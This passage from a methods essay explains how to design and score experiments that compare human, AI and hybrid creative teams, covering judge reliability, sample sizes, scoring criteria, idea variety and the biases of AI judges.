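An experimenter can always raise agreement by asking judges to talk until they agree. *Does Interdisciplinary Creative Coding Boost Creativity?* (Duyver, Groeneveld and Aerts, 2023) compared software students, design students and mixed pairs on an open-ended programming task. Five members of the teaching staff, three of them co-authors, spent one minute on each of 19 anonymous projects and scored its creativity from 1 to 10. The standard deviation of their scores was above 1.80 on 5 projects, so the judges discussed those projects and scored them again until every standard deviation was below 1.80.

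After such a procedure, low disagreement is guaranteed, so it is no longer evidence about the work. Suppose five judges give a project 9, 9, 8, 3 and 3. The average is 6.4 and the standard deviation is 3.1. If each judge moves halfway to the average, the standard deviation falls to 1.6, which is within the limit, and the average is still 6.4. Similarly, if the four experts in the product-design experiment had all moved their scores halfway to the panel's average for each proposal, their ICC would have risen from 0.44 to about 0.8 without changing the ranking of the proposals.

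Such a procedure also changes only the scores of projects that divided the panel, which may be the most original ones.

Duyver and colleagues considered formal reliability measures irrelevant because the standard deviation between judges averaged only 1.44. But reliability also depends on how much the projects vary in quality. If the standard deviation of the projects' true quality was 1, a single judge's ICC for absolute agreement would be about 1 / (1 + 1.44²), or 0.33. The three groups' average scores ranged only from 6.04 to 6.88.

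### How many teams an arm needs

A panel that agrees perfectly can say which of two campaigns it prefers. To learn whether hybrid teams generally make better campaigns than human teams, an experimenter needs enough teams to average out differences in talent and luck. The usual aim is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference with a test at the 5% significance level. The number of teams in each arm is then roughly

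n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

where d is the effect size. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. Because d is squared, detecting half the effect takes four times as many teams.

| Effect size | Example | Teams in each arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | Effect that Huang and colleagues planned to detect | about 30 |
| 0.50 | Hybrid teams' lead in the invented campaign contest | 63 |
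| 0.35 | Close to individuals' gain from AI at Procter & Gamble | 128 |
| 0.23 | Average shortfall of hybrid teams (Vaccaro and colleagues) | 297 |
| 0.15 | Pairs' gain from AI at Procter & Gamble | 698 |

With only 20 teams in each arm, the invented contest would have missed a true difference of 0.5 about two-thirds of the time. At Procter & Gamble, the arms were large enough to detect the gain for individuals, but the two arms of pairs, with 115 and 126 solutions, were far too small to determine whether a gain of 0.15 was real.

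Adding judges makes each team's score more accurate, but only up to a point. If d is the difference in true quality and R is the reliability of the panel's average, the experimenter needs 15.7 / (R × d²) teams. The table assumes that d is 0.5 and that the judges are as reliable as those who rated usefulness for Hu and colleagues.

| Judges | Reliability of their average | Teams in each arm |
|---|---|---|
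| 1 | 0.38 | 168 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 98 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 84 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 74 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 64 |

Going from one judge to five halves the number of teams needed, but going from ten judges to a hundred reduces it by only ten teams per arm. Even with perfect judges, a study would need 63 teams per arm, because teams that work in the same way still differ in quality.

Extra AI entries can't make up for a shortage of human teams either. Comparing 30 human teams with 3,000 independent AI entries gives about the same precision as comparing 59 of each. In practice the AI entries are less independent, since many come from the same model with the same instructions.

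### What one team per arm can show

With one team in each arm, as in the Ogilvy and Lloyds test, the judges may measure the three campaigns very accurately and still learn almost nothing about the three ways of working. If all three methods were equally good, the hybrid team would still win one time in three. If hybrid teams were better than human teams by 0.23 standard deviations, a hybrid team would beat a human team only about 56 times in 100.

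If earlier contests had shown how much teams usually vary, the organiser could judge whether a gap between two teams was unusually large. The gap would have to be about 2.8 standard deviations to be significant at the 5% level, and few advertising contests could produce one that large.

The client can still use a contest like this to choose a campaign. It can also show that something is possible, for example that an AI-only team can produce a strategy that professionals can't identify as AI-made. Watching the teams work may suggest ideas worth testing. Giving the same three teams ten more briefs would show which team was best, but not whether its advantage came from the method or the people using it.

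### Teams, tasks and judges as samples

Experimenters want their conclusions to apply beyond the teams, tasks and judges in their experiment. These are therefore three separate samples, and a large sample of one cannot make up for a small sample of another.

Counting every score as independent evidence overstates how much evidence there is. Huang and colleagues collected 1,573 ratings of about 394 proposals, but the proposals came from only 148 teams. Proposals by the same team tend to be similar in quality, with a correlation of about 0.71 based on the variances Huang and colleagues report. If the ratings were free of error, the 394 proposals would provide only about as much information as 180 independent ones.

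A mixed model, a form of regression, takes these connections into account. It treats each score as

score = overall average + arm + task + team + judge + leftover

The arm is a fixed effect, meaning that the experimenter wants to compare these particular arms. Task, team and judge are random effects, meaning that the model treats each as a draw from a wider population and estimates how much that population varies. The margin of error is wider when there are few draws or they differ a lot. The model can also adjust for generous judges when not every judge scores every entry, as long as the judges' assignments overlap.

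In their version of the model, Huang and colleagues found that differences in how generously experts scored accounted for 54% of the variance in scores, differences between teams for 10%, differences between a team's own proposals for 4%, and leftover variation for 31%. The differences in generosity did not distort the comparison between arms because every expert scored every proposal. If the strictest expert had scored one arm and the most generous another, the 2.3-point gap between those experts would have been more than four times the largest real difference between arms.

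In Hu and colleagues' analysis, the margin of error depended heavily on whether they treated each idea as independent. When they did, and adjusted for the problem, the AI's lead in creativity was 0.146, with a 95% interval from 0.135 to 0.156. When they instead used random effects for the problem and for the team or AI set-up that produced the idea, the lead was 0.132, and the interval was more than four times as wide, from 0.086 to 0.179. The AI's lead is still clear, partly because it appeared on every problem, from 0.10 on staff turnover to 0.20 on supply chains. But Hu and colleagues averaged the five judges' scores beforehand, so the interval does not account for how the gap might differ with five other judges.

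Judges can differ in this way as well as in generosity. One of the four experts in the product-design experiment saw an effect of only 0.12 from early access to AI, while another saw 0.88. To allow for this, the experimenter has to let the gap between arms vary from judge to judge in the model, and likewise from task to task. If every judge scores every entry, the squared standard error of the gap is then

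SE² = 2 × V(team) / n + V(gap across tasks) / t + V(gap across judges) / k + 2 × V(leftover) / (n × k)

where V means variance, n is the number of teams per arm, t the number of tasks and k the number of judges. Adding teams shrinks only the first and last terms. For the table, suppose that teams' true quality has a standard deviation of 1, that single judges have a consistency of 0.375, and that the gap between arms has a standard deviation of 0.2 both across tasks and across judges. The last column gives the smallest gap the experiment would detect 80% of the time.

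| Teams in each arm | Tasks | Judges | Standard error | Smallest detectable gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 | 5 | 0.33 | 0.93 |
| 30 | 12 | 15 | 0.28 | 0.79 |
| 300 | 3 | 5 | 0.17 | 0.49 |
| 300 | 12 | 15 | 0.12 | 0.32 |

Adding tasks and judges helps only a little with 30 teams in each arm, because most of the error then comes from differences between teams, but it helps a lot with 300. An experiment with three tasks and five judges could not detect a gap smaller than about 0.41, however many teams took part.

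These figures are somewhat optimistic, because three tasks or five judges are too few to estimate with any confidence how much a gap varies. Huang and colleagues had three tasks, each of which combined two everyday objects, such as a refrigerator and a calendar. They treated the task as a fixed effect, which is a common choice with so few. Their margin of error therefore applies only to those three tasks, and extending the result to other design work is a matter of judgment.

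## How the choice of criteria decides the winner

An experimenter with a reliable panel and enough teams still has to decide what the judges score and how to turn their scores into a winner. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026) scored the same 400 product ideas in several ways, and the winner changed with the measure.

The task was to invent a physical product for college students that could sell for $50 or less. Half of the ideas came from students on an American MBA course in 2021, before AI tools were widely available. GPT-4 generated the other half, 100 from the same instructions the students received and 100 more after being given six successful ideas from earlier classes. One online panel rated how likely its members would be to buy each product, and another rated each product's novelty. Software measured how much the ideas in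 each set differed from one another.

| Measure | Students | GPT-4, same instructions | GPT-4, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to buy | 40.4% | 46.4% | 49.3% |
| Ideas among the 40 that people most wanted to buy | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Novelty | 40.6% | 36.7% | 36.1% |
| Variety (higher is more varied) | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.57 |

GPT-4 wins if the company wants products that people say they would buy, but the students win if it wants novelty or a varied set to choose from. The two tie if it wants ideas that are both novel and appealing, since Terwiesch and colleagues found that the students and GPT-4 had the same number of ideas above the median on both ratings.

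### One rating or several

Researchers usually call an idea creative if it is both novel and useful. Some ask judges for a single creativity rating, and others ask for separate ratings of novelty and usefulness.

A judge who gives a single overall rating can consider qualities that a scoresheet leaves out. *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity* (2026) sorts the standards for judging creativity into seven dimensions. Besides novelty and usefulness, they include the pleasure an idea gives, its effect on relationships between people, and its fashionability. Pleasure may matter more than novelty in a holiday campaign, but a judge who can score only novelty and usefulness cannot record it.

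Rating each criterion separately shows where a win came from, which a single score would hide. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey of tests of AI research, recommends separate ratings for novelty and feasibility. It notes that the AI led on novelty in the earlier Stanford study, but the difference in feasibility was not significant.

The separate ratings don't always favour the same side. Hu and colleagues and Luan and colleagues found AI ahead on novelty, while Terwiesch and colleagues found it slightly behind. Terwiesch and colleagues also cite two conflicting studies of business ideas. In one, AI did better on strategic viability but worse on novelty. In the other, it did better on both novelty and benefit to customers, although only one expert rated novelty. Instructions may explain part of the difference between the Hu and Terwiesch results, since Hu and colleagues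 asked every team, human or AI, for an idea that was both novel and useful, whereas Terwiesch and colleagues did not ask GPT-4 for novelty. The AI systems also differed.

The criterion can also decide which AI set-up looks best. In the experiment by Luan and colleagues, the pairs of AI agents scored highest on novelty, but only the single AI produced more useful ideas than the human pairs on all three problems. Hu and colleagues gave some teams of GPT-4.1 agents personas, which are descriptions of the character each agent should adopt. Teams whose agents all had the same persona scored lower on novelty than teams without personas (0.461 against 0.541) but higher on usefulness (0.587 against 0.534). The creativity scores of these two kinds of team were too close to tell apart.

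Novelty is also hard to measure. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) reanalysed 228 expert ratings of 98 proposals from the earlier Stanford study, repeatedly splitting each proposal's ratings into two random groups and comparing the groups' averages. For novelty, the correlation between the averages was only 0.26, or about 0.42 after adjusting for the small size of the groups. Such ratings can still help compare two arms over many proposals, but they are a poor basis for choosing one proposal over another.

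### Adding or multiplying

An experimenter who collects separate ratings needs a rule for combining them. If she adds them, a high rating on one criterion can make up for a low rating on another. Multiplying them, as Hu and colleagues did, fits the usual definition of creativity better, because an idea with no use scores zero however novel it is.

But the ranking by product, unlike the ranking by sum, depends on where the scale starts. Suppose idea A scores 10 for novelty and 2 for usefulness, and idea B scores 6 and 3. Idea A wins by addition (12 to 9) and by multiplication (20 to 18). Hu and colleagues rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1 before multiplying. If the original scale runs from 1 to 10, idea A then gets 1.00 × 0.11 = 0.11 and idea B gets 0.56 × 0.22 = 0.12, so idea B wins.

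Multiplying novelty by usefulness also widened the AI's lead in that contest. If the two had been unrelated among the human ideas, their creativity scores would have averaged 0.309 × 0.569 = 0.176. They averaged 0.151, which is 14% lower, because the more novel human ideas tended to be less useful. For the AI ideas, the same calculation gives a reduction of only 4%. The AI still won when Hu and colleagues added the two scores instead.

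### Expert intuition or a written rubric

Judges who follow a written rubric are somewhat less independent than judges using Amabile's method, but outsiders can see what the judges rewarded and recalculate the result with other weights.

A rubric's small print can matter as much as its headings. In the product-design experiment by Huang and colleagues, experts rated proposals from 1 to 7 on several qualities, and the researchers combined the ratings:

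creativity = 0.70 × originality + 0.15 × appropriateness + 0.15 × elaboration

Appropriateness means usefulness, feasibility and fit with a real need, and elaboration means how well developed the proposal is. The originality score combined 90% of the experts' originality rating with 10% of a score for the number of distinct features, plus a bonus of up to one point for a creative product name. A creative name could therefore add up to 0.70 points to the final score, while going from one feature to five added 0.35.

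Neither item produced the experiment's main result, a gap of 0.36 points between two arms. Either could have produced a gap that small, but the gap was also 0.36 on the plain originality rating. Readers can check this only because Huang and colleagues published the rubric and the results for each part.

### Early and late access to AI

Huang and colleagues wanted to know whether it matters when a team gets AI. Each of their 148 student teams had 40 minutes to design one or more products, with 15 minutes for collecting ideas, then 15 for choosing and developing the best ones, and a final 10 for checking. They randomly assigned the teams to five schedules of access to the same AI model, DeepSeek V3.2.

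| Access to AI | Average rating | Proposals per team |
|---|---|---|
| While collecting ideas (early) | 4.88 | 2.87 |
| Throughout | 4.87 | 2.50 |
| While collecting ideas, with a warning not to rely on it | 4.71 | 2.24 |
| While choosing and developing (late) | 4.52 | 3.63 |
| None | 4.39 | 2.10 |

The four raters did not know which team or arm a proposal came from. According to the paper's main text, all four had five to ten years of industry experience, but the appendix lists two as doctoral researchers. Both this pair and the other pair rated early access above late access.

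Teams with early access to the AI scored 0.36 points higher than teams with late access (effect size g = 0.62), although both used it for the same length of time and about equally often. The evidence is fairly good but not overwhelming. The difference is significant at the usual 5% level after the correction for eight comparisons that the researchers chose in advance (p = 0.048), but not after either of two stricter corrections.

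The researchers' explanation is that teams have to choose among early ideas, whereas late ideas arrive after the choice has been made. Teams with early AI access had written down about 20 distinct ideas by the end of the first stage, compared with about 4 for teams without AI, and then cut them to fewer than three proposals. Teams with late access also had about 4 ideas at that point, but they largely dropped them and started searching again. Only 5% of their final text matched anything from the first stage, compared with 71% for teams with early access. They had little time left to compare the new ideas, so they tended to keep them.

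### What an extra proposal is worth

Teams with late access to AI submitted 73% more proposals than teams without AI. Their proposals scored only 0.13 points higher on average, a gain that could easily be due to chance. Whether late access helped therefore depends on whether the criteria reward submitting more proposals.

Suppose the organiser adds a credit of c points for every proposal a team submits:

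score = average rating + c × number of proposals

Two arms tie when the credit for the extra proposals equals the gap in average ratings. Early access led late access by 0.356 points, and teams with late access submitted 0.77 more proposals, so

c = 0.356 / 0.77 ≈ 0.46

| Credit per proposal | Early access | Late access | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.88 | 4.52 | 4.39 |
| 0.1 | 5.17 | 4.88 | 4.60 |
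| 0.46 | 6.20 | 6.19 | 5.36 |
| 0.6 | 6.60 | 6.70 | 5.65 |

A credit of 0.46 is large, since teams' average ratings within an arm had a standard deviation of only 0.5 to 0.7. But a much smaller credit is enough to change the conclusion about whether late access is better than no AI. With a credit of 0.1, the lead of the late-access teams grows from 0.13 to 0.28 and becomes statistically significant (p = 0.043). The late-access teams were already ahead, but a company reading the results would now conclude that late access works.

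Either rule can be reasonable. A company that wants many options to test may be willing to pay for each one, but a company that has to build whatever the team recommends gains nothing from a third proposal that is worse than the first two.

### Average, best and total

Huang and colleagues also scored each team by its best proposal and by the total of its ratings. The table shows how far each arm led the teams without AI.

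| | Average proposal | Best proposal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early access | 0.49 | 0.65 | 4.25 |
| Late access | 0.12 | 0.43 | 6.31 |
| Access throughout | 0.47 | 0.54 | 2.85 |

Early access scores highest on the average and on the best proposal. Late access scores highest on the total, although its lead over early access could be due to chance. Late access does not detectably improve the average, but it clearly improves the best proposal (p = 0.001).

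Average quality is a suitable criterion when a client will receive a typical piece of work, such as a routine weekly advertisement. But it penalises a team for submitting a weak idea alongside a brilliant one, even if the client could ignore the weak one.

Judging each arm by its best idea suits a client who will use only one. Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich made this case in *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea* (2010), arguing that the quality of the best idea depends on the number of ideas, their average quality and how much their quality varies. A wide spread helps because a company can discard its failures. Suppose one arm's ideas average 6.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and another's average 6.0 with a standard deviation of 1.5. By the earlier arithmetic for the best of several drafts, the best of 20 ideas will average about 7.4 from the first arm and 8.8 from the second.

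Huang and colleagues scored each team by averaging the highest score that each of the four judges gave any of its proposals. This measure assumes that the client can recognise the best idea. It also favours teams that submit more proposals, partly because of errors in the ratings. A team with four proposals gave each judge more chances to overrate one than a team with two, and the judges' highest scores could be for different proposals.

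The total score is the easiest criterion to inflate. A proposal rated 1, the lowest possible score, still adds a point, so a team can always raise its total by submitting more proposals. The total is useful only if every proposal above some minimum standard has value to the client, and it should then include only those proposals.

### Variety

A set of ideas can also be judged by how much they differ. Researchers usually have a language model turn each idea's text into a list of numbers, so that ideas with similar meanings get similar lists. They then calculate the similarity of every pair:

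variety = 1 − average similarity of all pairs

For example, an adjustable book holder and a laptop riser count as similar ideas, while a strap that attaches a water bottle to a backpack is very different from both.

Variety is a property of a set of entries, so an organiser who scores entries one at a time will miss it. Doshi and Hauser (2024) gave some writers story ideas generated by AI. According to *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026), judges rated the individual stories as more creative, but the stories were more alike across writers. Meincke and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an experiment in which people used ChatGPT for everyday problems such as choosing a gift. The original researchers had designed that experiment to measure individual creativity, not the variety of the group's ideas.

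*Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 28 studies with 8,214 participants. People with AI scored higher on creativity than people without it (g = 0.27), but their ideas were much less varied (g = −0.86). These effect sizes are hard to compare, so the second is not necessarily three times as important. An idea's average similarity to a large set of others usually varies little from idea to idea, and dividing a difference in means by a small spread produces a large effect size.

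Terwiesch and colleagues tested whether AI's ideas were alike only in their wording. When they had an AI model rephrase all 400 product ideas, 80–90% of the gap in variety remained. They also reanalysed ideas from three other studies, and the AI ideas were less varied in every comparison.

Newer work suggests that the loss of variety depends heavily on how people use AI. Most later models Terwiesch and colleagues tried produced more varied ideas than the original GPT-4, which scored 0.59 for variety. GPT-4 Turbo reached 0.76, just below the students' 0.77. OpenAI's o3-mini scored only 0.50, partly because it kept proposing desk organisers. Mixing ideas from four companies' models gave 0.76, statistically level with the students, as did giving GPT-4o random personas, such as a nursing student who works nights. Asking GPT-4o to make its ideas bolder backfired, because it added scents to many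 of them.

Other researchers doubt that mixing models solves the problem. *IDEAFix* (2026) found that models from different companies converged on similar solutions, mostly digital ones. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) concludes that spreading users across AI providers doesn't restore the lost variety. Both findings are compatible with the result for product ideas, because the average distance between ideas can recover while some kinds of idea are still missing. When Terwiesch and colleagues increased the number of GPT-4o ideas from 100 to 1,000, the ideas came steadily closer to the students' on average, but the student idea that was hardest to match stayed almost as far away.

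Variety also has a drawback, because the further a student's idea was from anything GPT-4 had proposed, the less interested people were in buying it. Variety matters most to a client who will test many ideas, or to a research funder that does not want a hundred versions of one proposal. A client who buys one campaign can mostly ignore variety, unless rivals are using the same AI and their campaigns all come out alike.

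### Length and polish as hidden criteria

Judges may also reward qualities that are not on the scoresheet, such as length, which Kornish and Jones found raises ratings. If nobody measures length and polish, they become unintended criteria.

Terwiesch and colleagues tested whether polished writing explained GPT-4's lead by having it rewrite all 200 student ideas in its own style, which raised their average length from 63 words to 82. New raters, none of whom saw both versions of an idea, were only 0.9 percentage points more willing to buy the rewritten products, a difference that could be chance. The data are compatible with a gain of up to 2.3 points, so polish could account for at most about 40% of GPT-4's 5.9-point lead over students given the same instructions. However, the students may have been unusually good at pitching ideas, and rewriting might help weaker writers more.

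Adjusting scores for length risks removing credit for useful detail. A campaign plan that explains how to reach customers is longer and better than one that doesn't. The experimenter should report the gap between arms with and without the adjustment. If the gap remains after the adjustment, length did not cause it. If it disappears, she needs to test shortened versions to tell whether the judges rewarded padding or useful detail.

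Another approach is to make the hidden criterion explicit. Huang and colleagues told their judges not to reward longer text for its own sake and to score writing quality separately. They left that score out of the creativity formula, but readers who think writing should count can add it back.

### Why the criteria have to come first

Teams work towards whatever they think will win, so they need to know the criteria. Huang and colleagues told their teams that experts would look mainly at creativity and feasibility, and less at quantity. But the formula for the main score gave a small weight to the number of features and none to the number of proposals. The extra proposals from the teams with late access therefore earned no credit, although some may have been a sensible response to the announcement.

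Fixing the criteria early also keeps the scores from influencing the organiser's choice of criteria. An organiser who has seen the scores can choose between several weightings, between adding and multiplying, and between the average, the best and the total. A preferred arm then has a good chance of coming first under some rule, and the organiser may honestly believe that this rule was the natural one. Huang and colleagues registered the average as their main outcome before collecting data, so readers can treat the best and the total as extra information.

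One argument against telling teams too much about the scoring is that a team that knows a clever name is worth 0.70 points will spend time on names. An AI system can also revise its entry against a published rubric for as long as the rules allow. A reasonable compromise is to give every team the same criteria and weights with the brief, give the detailed scoring instructions to an outsider before judging, and publish those instructions with the results.

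### Testing the ranking with other weights

Weights are partly a matter of opinion, so the organiser should show how changing them affects the result. Suppose judges score three campaigns from 1 to 10 on insight and on craft. The human-only campaign gets 5 and 8, the AI-only campaign 8 and 5, and the hybrid campaign 7 and 7.

| Weight on insight | Human-only | AI-only | Hybrid | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
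| 20% | 7.4 | 5.6 | 7.0 | Human-only |
| 50% | 6.5 | 6.5 | 7.0 | Hybrid |
| 80% | 5.6 | 7.4 | 7.0 | AI-only |

The hybrid campaign wins whenever insight counts for between a third and two thirds of the score, even though it is not the best on either criterion. The same may have happened in the Lloyds test, whose organisers published no weights.

The most useful figure is the weight at which the winner changes. In the contest between students and GPT-4 under the same instructions, GPT-4 led by 6.0 points on intention to buy and trailed by 3.9 on novelty. The two tie when novelty's weight is 6.0 / (6.0 + 3.9), or about 61%. On these figures, the students would win with the 70% weight that Huang and colleagues gave to originality, and GPT-4 would win with equal weights. Taking both gaps to the ends of their margins of error moves the tipping point anywhere from about 31% to 90%, so the data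 don't settle which side wins at equal weights.

Weights also mean little unless the organiser says how she scaled the scores. If novelty scores range from 1 to 10 and usefulness scores only from 5 to 7, equal weights give novelty most of the influence on the ranking. Dividing each criterion's scores by their standard deviation before weighting prevents this.

Changing the weights can't change the winner when one condition scores higher on every criterion. Early access beat late access on originality, appropriateness and elaboration, so it wins however an organiser weights those three. It loses its lead only if the organiser adds something else to the formula, such as a large enough credit for each proposal. Publishing every judge's score on every criterion, along with the number of proposals and the length of each entry, lets readers apply the criteria that matter to them.

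## Who should judge: specialists, lay people or AI

After settling the criteria, the organiser has to decide who will apply them. She can recruit specialists, who make or commission such work for a living, or lay people, who may be its customers. She can also have an AI system score everything. These judges often rank the same work differently, so the choice can change which team wins.

### Specialists and lay people

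The case for specialists is that judges need to know a field to recognise good work in it. The psychologists James Kaufman, John Baer and their colleagues tested this by having experts and non-experts rate the same writing. The non-experts' ratings of poems were inconsistent and did not match the experts', but the two groups' ratings of short stories were closer. The need for expertise seems to vary by field, perhaps because more people read stories than poems.

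Lay judges and specialist editors can disagree widely, as they did on the 90 poems that Sawicki and colleagues used. A third of the poems came from *Poetry* magazine, a third from smaller magazines and a third from the amateur website. Lay judges' ratings correlated negatively with the prestige of the source for quality (−0.33) and skill (−0.35). Only their novelty ratings correlated positively with it (0.38).

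Those figures treat the editors' taste as the right answer. A publisher of greeting cards could reasonably prefer the lay judges' ranking, because its customers are more like them than like the editors of *Poetry*. Similarly, consumers' ratings of Quirky's household products predicted sales better than experts' did. Lay judges suit work that has to please people like themselves. But customers can't easily tell whether a holiday campaign breaks advertising rules or would cost twice its budget, so an organiser may want customers to score its appeal and specialists to score its feasibility.

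### What averaging many judges can do

Defenders of lay judges add that they are cheap, so an organiser can recruit enough of them for their individual errors to average out. How far this helps depends on two correlations. Let v be the correlation between one judge's scores and the result the client cares about, such as sales, and r the correlation between the scores of two judges of the same kind. The average of k judges then has a correlation with the result of

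V(k) = v × √k / √(1 + (k − 1) × r)

As k grows, V approaches v / √r. An extra judge adds more when the judges agree less with one another. The table uses invented values of v and r.

| Judges | v | r | 1 judge | 5 judges | 20 judges | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lay people | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Specialists | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| One AI system, run repeatedly | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

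One specialist is a much better judge than one lay person here, but 20 lay people together judge better than five specialists. The AI system judges better than any single person, but running it more times barely improves its judgments because each run repeats the same mistakes.

Averaging lay judges' ratings helps only if their taste agrees at least slightly with the standard being used. If v is negative, as it was for most ratings of the poems, adding judges makes the average more reliably wrong by the editors' standard.

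### Adding ChatGPT to a panel of four

AI judges cost little, don't get tired and can score thousands of entries. On the 90 poems, they also agreed much more closely with the editors than the lay judges did. When Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o, two models from 2024, ranked 15 poems at a time, their quality ratings correlated at about 0.8 with the prestige of the source. The models may have seen some of the published poems during training, which the lay judges probably had not.

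Addis, Attanasi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating creative work with artificial intelligence*, compared an AI judge with a human panel that followed Amabile's method. Both judged 30 pieces that professionals from the creative industries had made in an earlier experiment in Strasbourg: ten drawings that had to include certain shapes, ten ways of getting from the number 27 to 6, and ten stories that had to include ten given words. Two master's students, a postdoctoral researcher and a professional artist scored the pieces in 2016. ChatGPT 5.2 later scored each piece from 1 to 10 in 20 separate sessions. Neither the panel nor ChatGPT was given a definition of creativity.

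The first four rows of the table give Cronbach's alpha. The ranges in the second row come from the most and least typical of the 20 ChatGPT sessions, and the third row was calculated with the Spearman-Brown formula.

| | Drawings | Mathematics | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four human judges | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| The same four and ChatGPT | 0.92–0.93 | 0.75–0.79 | 0.67–0.69 |
| Expected after adding a fifth person who agrees as well as the first four | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
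| Twenty ChatGPT sessions | 0.996 | 0.977 | 0.999 |
| Correlation between ChatGPT's average scores and the human judges' ranking | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

By this measure, ChatGPT agreed with the panel about as well as another person would have. When it replaced one of the four judges instead of joining them, alpha was 0.73 to 0.80 across all 30 pieces, compared with 0.78 for the original panel.

The last two rows show why close agreement among AI judges is weak evidence that they are right. Scores for the stories agreed almost perfectly across the 20 ChatGPT sessions, but ChatGPT's ranking matched the human one only moderately. The human judges gave one story an average of 7, joint second out of ten, while ChatGPT gave it a 4 in all 20 sessions, second from bottom.

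Part of the mismatch comes from disagreement among the human judges, which limits how well anyone could match their average. The estimates are also very rough because there were ten pieces of each kind. The correlation for stories could be anywhere from zero to about 0.9.

ChatGPT also scored the mathematical pieces about two points higher on average than the human judges did. Addis and colleagues suggest that this could reflect a more inclusive standard, but it could equally be leniency. The higher scores matter mainly when the AI scores some entries and people score the rest.

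Using several AI models should help more than running one model repeatedly, but models trained on similar data may miss the same things. In the product-design experiment by Huang and colleagues, a panel of ten models did not detect the disadvantage of late access to AI that the human experts had found.

### How many experts a model can replace

Companies that collect ideas from the public pay experts to screen those ideas. Yang, Borah and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Augment or Substitute Human Experts in Idea Screening*, studied a platform where experts had rated 74,436 ideas from 153 contests for major advertisers. They trained a machine learning model on the experts' past ratings and the clients' final choices, then added the output of a language model.

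The combined system reduced the experts' work by 28.4%. Yang and colleagues attribute only a small part of this (3.8%) directly to the language model's output and the rest to giving more weight to experts whose scores matched what clients wanted. Three of ten experts became redundant without the language model, and five did with it. The experts the language model could best imitate were not necessarily the worst, so even a good expert can be redundant if a model duplicates her judgment.

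This evidence supports using AI to cut the cost of an existing panel. The system needed a long record of ratings and client choices, which a one-off contest between human, AI and hybrid teams does not have. It also learned to predict which ideas clients would choose, and those are not always the best ideas.

### When AI judges the work of AI

Addis and colleagues used only human-written pieces, so their experiment can't show whether ChatGPT would have favoured AI entries. This bias, called self-preference, would distort a contest with an AI-only arm. A model may rate writing like its own highly because it matches the patterns the model learned to produce. Using a judge model from a different company removes any preference for a model's own text, but the judge may still prefer AI text in general.

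AI judges can also favour longer answers. Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, found that some early AI judges preferred answers padded with reworded repetition. An AI-only arm can add such padding very easily. As with a biased human panel, scoring more entries does not remove the bias.

King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, collected 124 draft papers that academics had submitted since 2019 to rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays specialists to write anonymous reviews. The papers had received 134 human reviews, and 88% of the 74 authors who answered a survey rated their review as high or very high quality. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed each paper twice, once with only the manuscript and the human reviewers' instructions, and once with a purpose-built prompt and web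 access, which it used for about 12 searches per review.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 compared the AI and human reviews of each paper without being told which was which. It listed the topics relevant to the paper before it saw the reviews, so they could not influence the list. Former editors of major journals also judged a sample of the pairs of reviews blind. King and Worthington report that the AI reviews won on every criterion by wide margins, contained no invented sources and made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate.

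The researchers took several precautions against a biased judge. The AI model that wrote reviews and the one that judged them came from different companies. They rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style to test whether the judge was rewarding style. They also checked the reviews' claims against the manuscripts, which matters because a fluent review can be vague or wrong. The editors' verdicts are the most persuasive evidence, because people don't share a model's reasons for preferring AI text.

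Even with these precautions, scoring reviews on a list of topics favors AI, because it rewards coverage and an AI can cover every topic more easily than a busy academic. Broad coverage helps authors, though one precise criticism may be worth more than ten adequate ones. King and Worthington did not measure whether either kind of review led to better papers.

Earlier comparisons were more mixed. King and Worthington cite a comparison covering 119 articles submitted to *BMJ Open*, in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. They also cite one covering 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, where two editors who did not know the source of each review rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria. In the developers' own evaluation of CMU Paper Reviewer, an AI system from Carnegie Mellon University, scientists judged every point in a set of reviews. GPT-5.2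 matched or beat the top-rated human reviewer on 48.6% of papers. The top-rated reviewer is harder to match than a typical one, so this figure understates how well GPT-5.2 compares with typical reviewers.

An organiser using an AI judge for a contest can test it for self-preference by having a human panel score a random sample of entries from each arm. If the AI judge puts the AI-only arm ahead by 0.6 standard deviations on that sample and the human panel puts it ahead by 0.2, the AI judge favours AI work by about 0.4. She can then subtract that amount from the AI-only arm's lead in the AI judge's scores for the remaining entries. The sample has to be large enough to estimate this bias well.

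### TASTE

King and Worthington's editors agreed with the AI judge, but AI judges do much worse on some specialist work. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models choose between AI safety research proposals as experienced researchers do. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 prompts, such as why a defence that does well in tests fails in real use. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers to each prompt. They first worked alone, spending about six minutes on each proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

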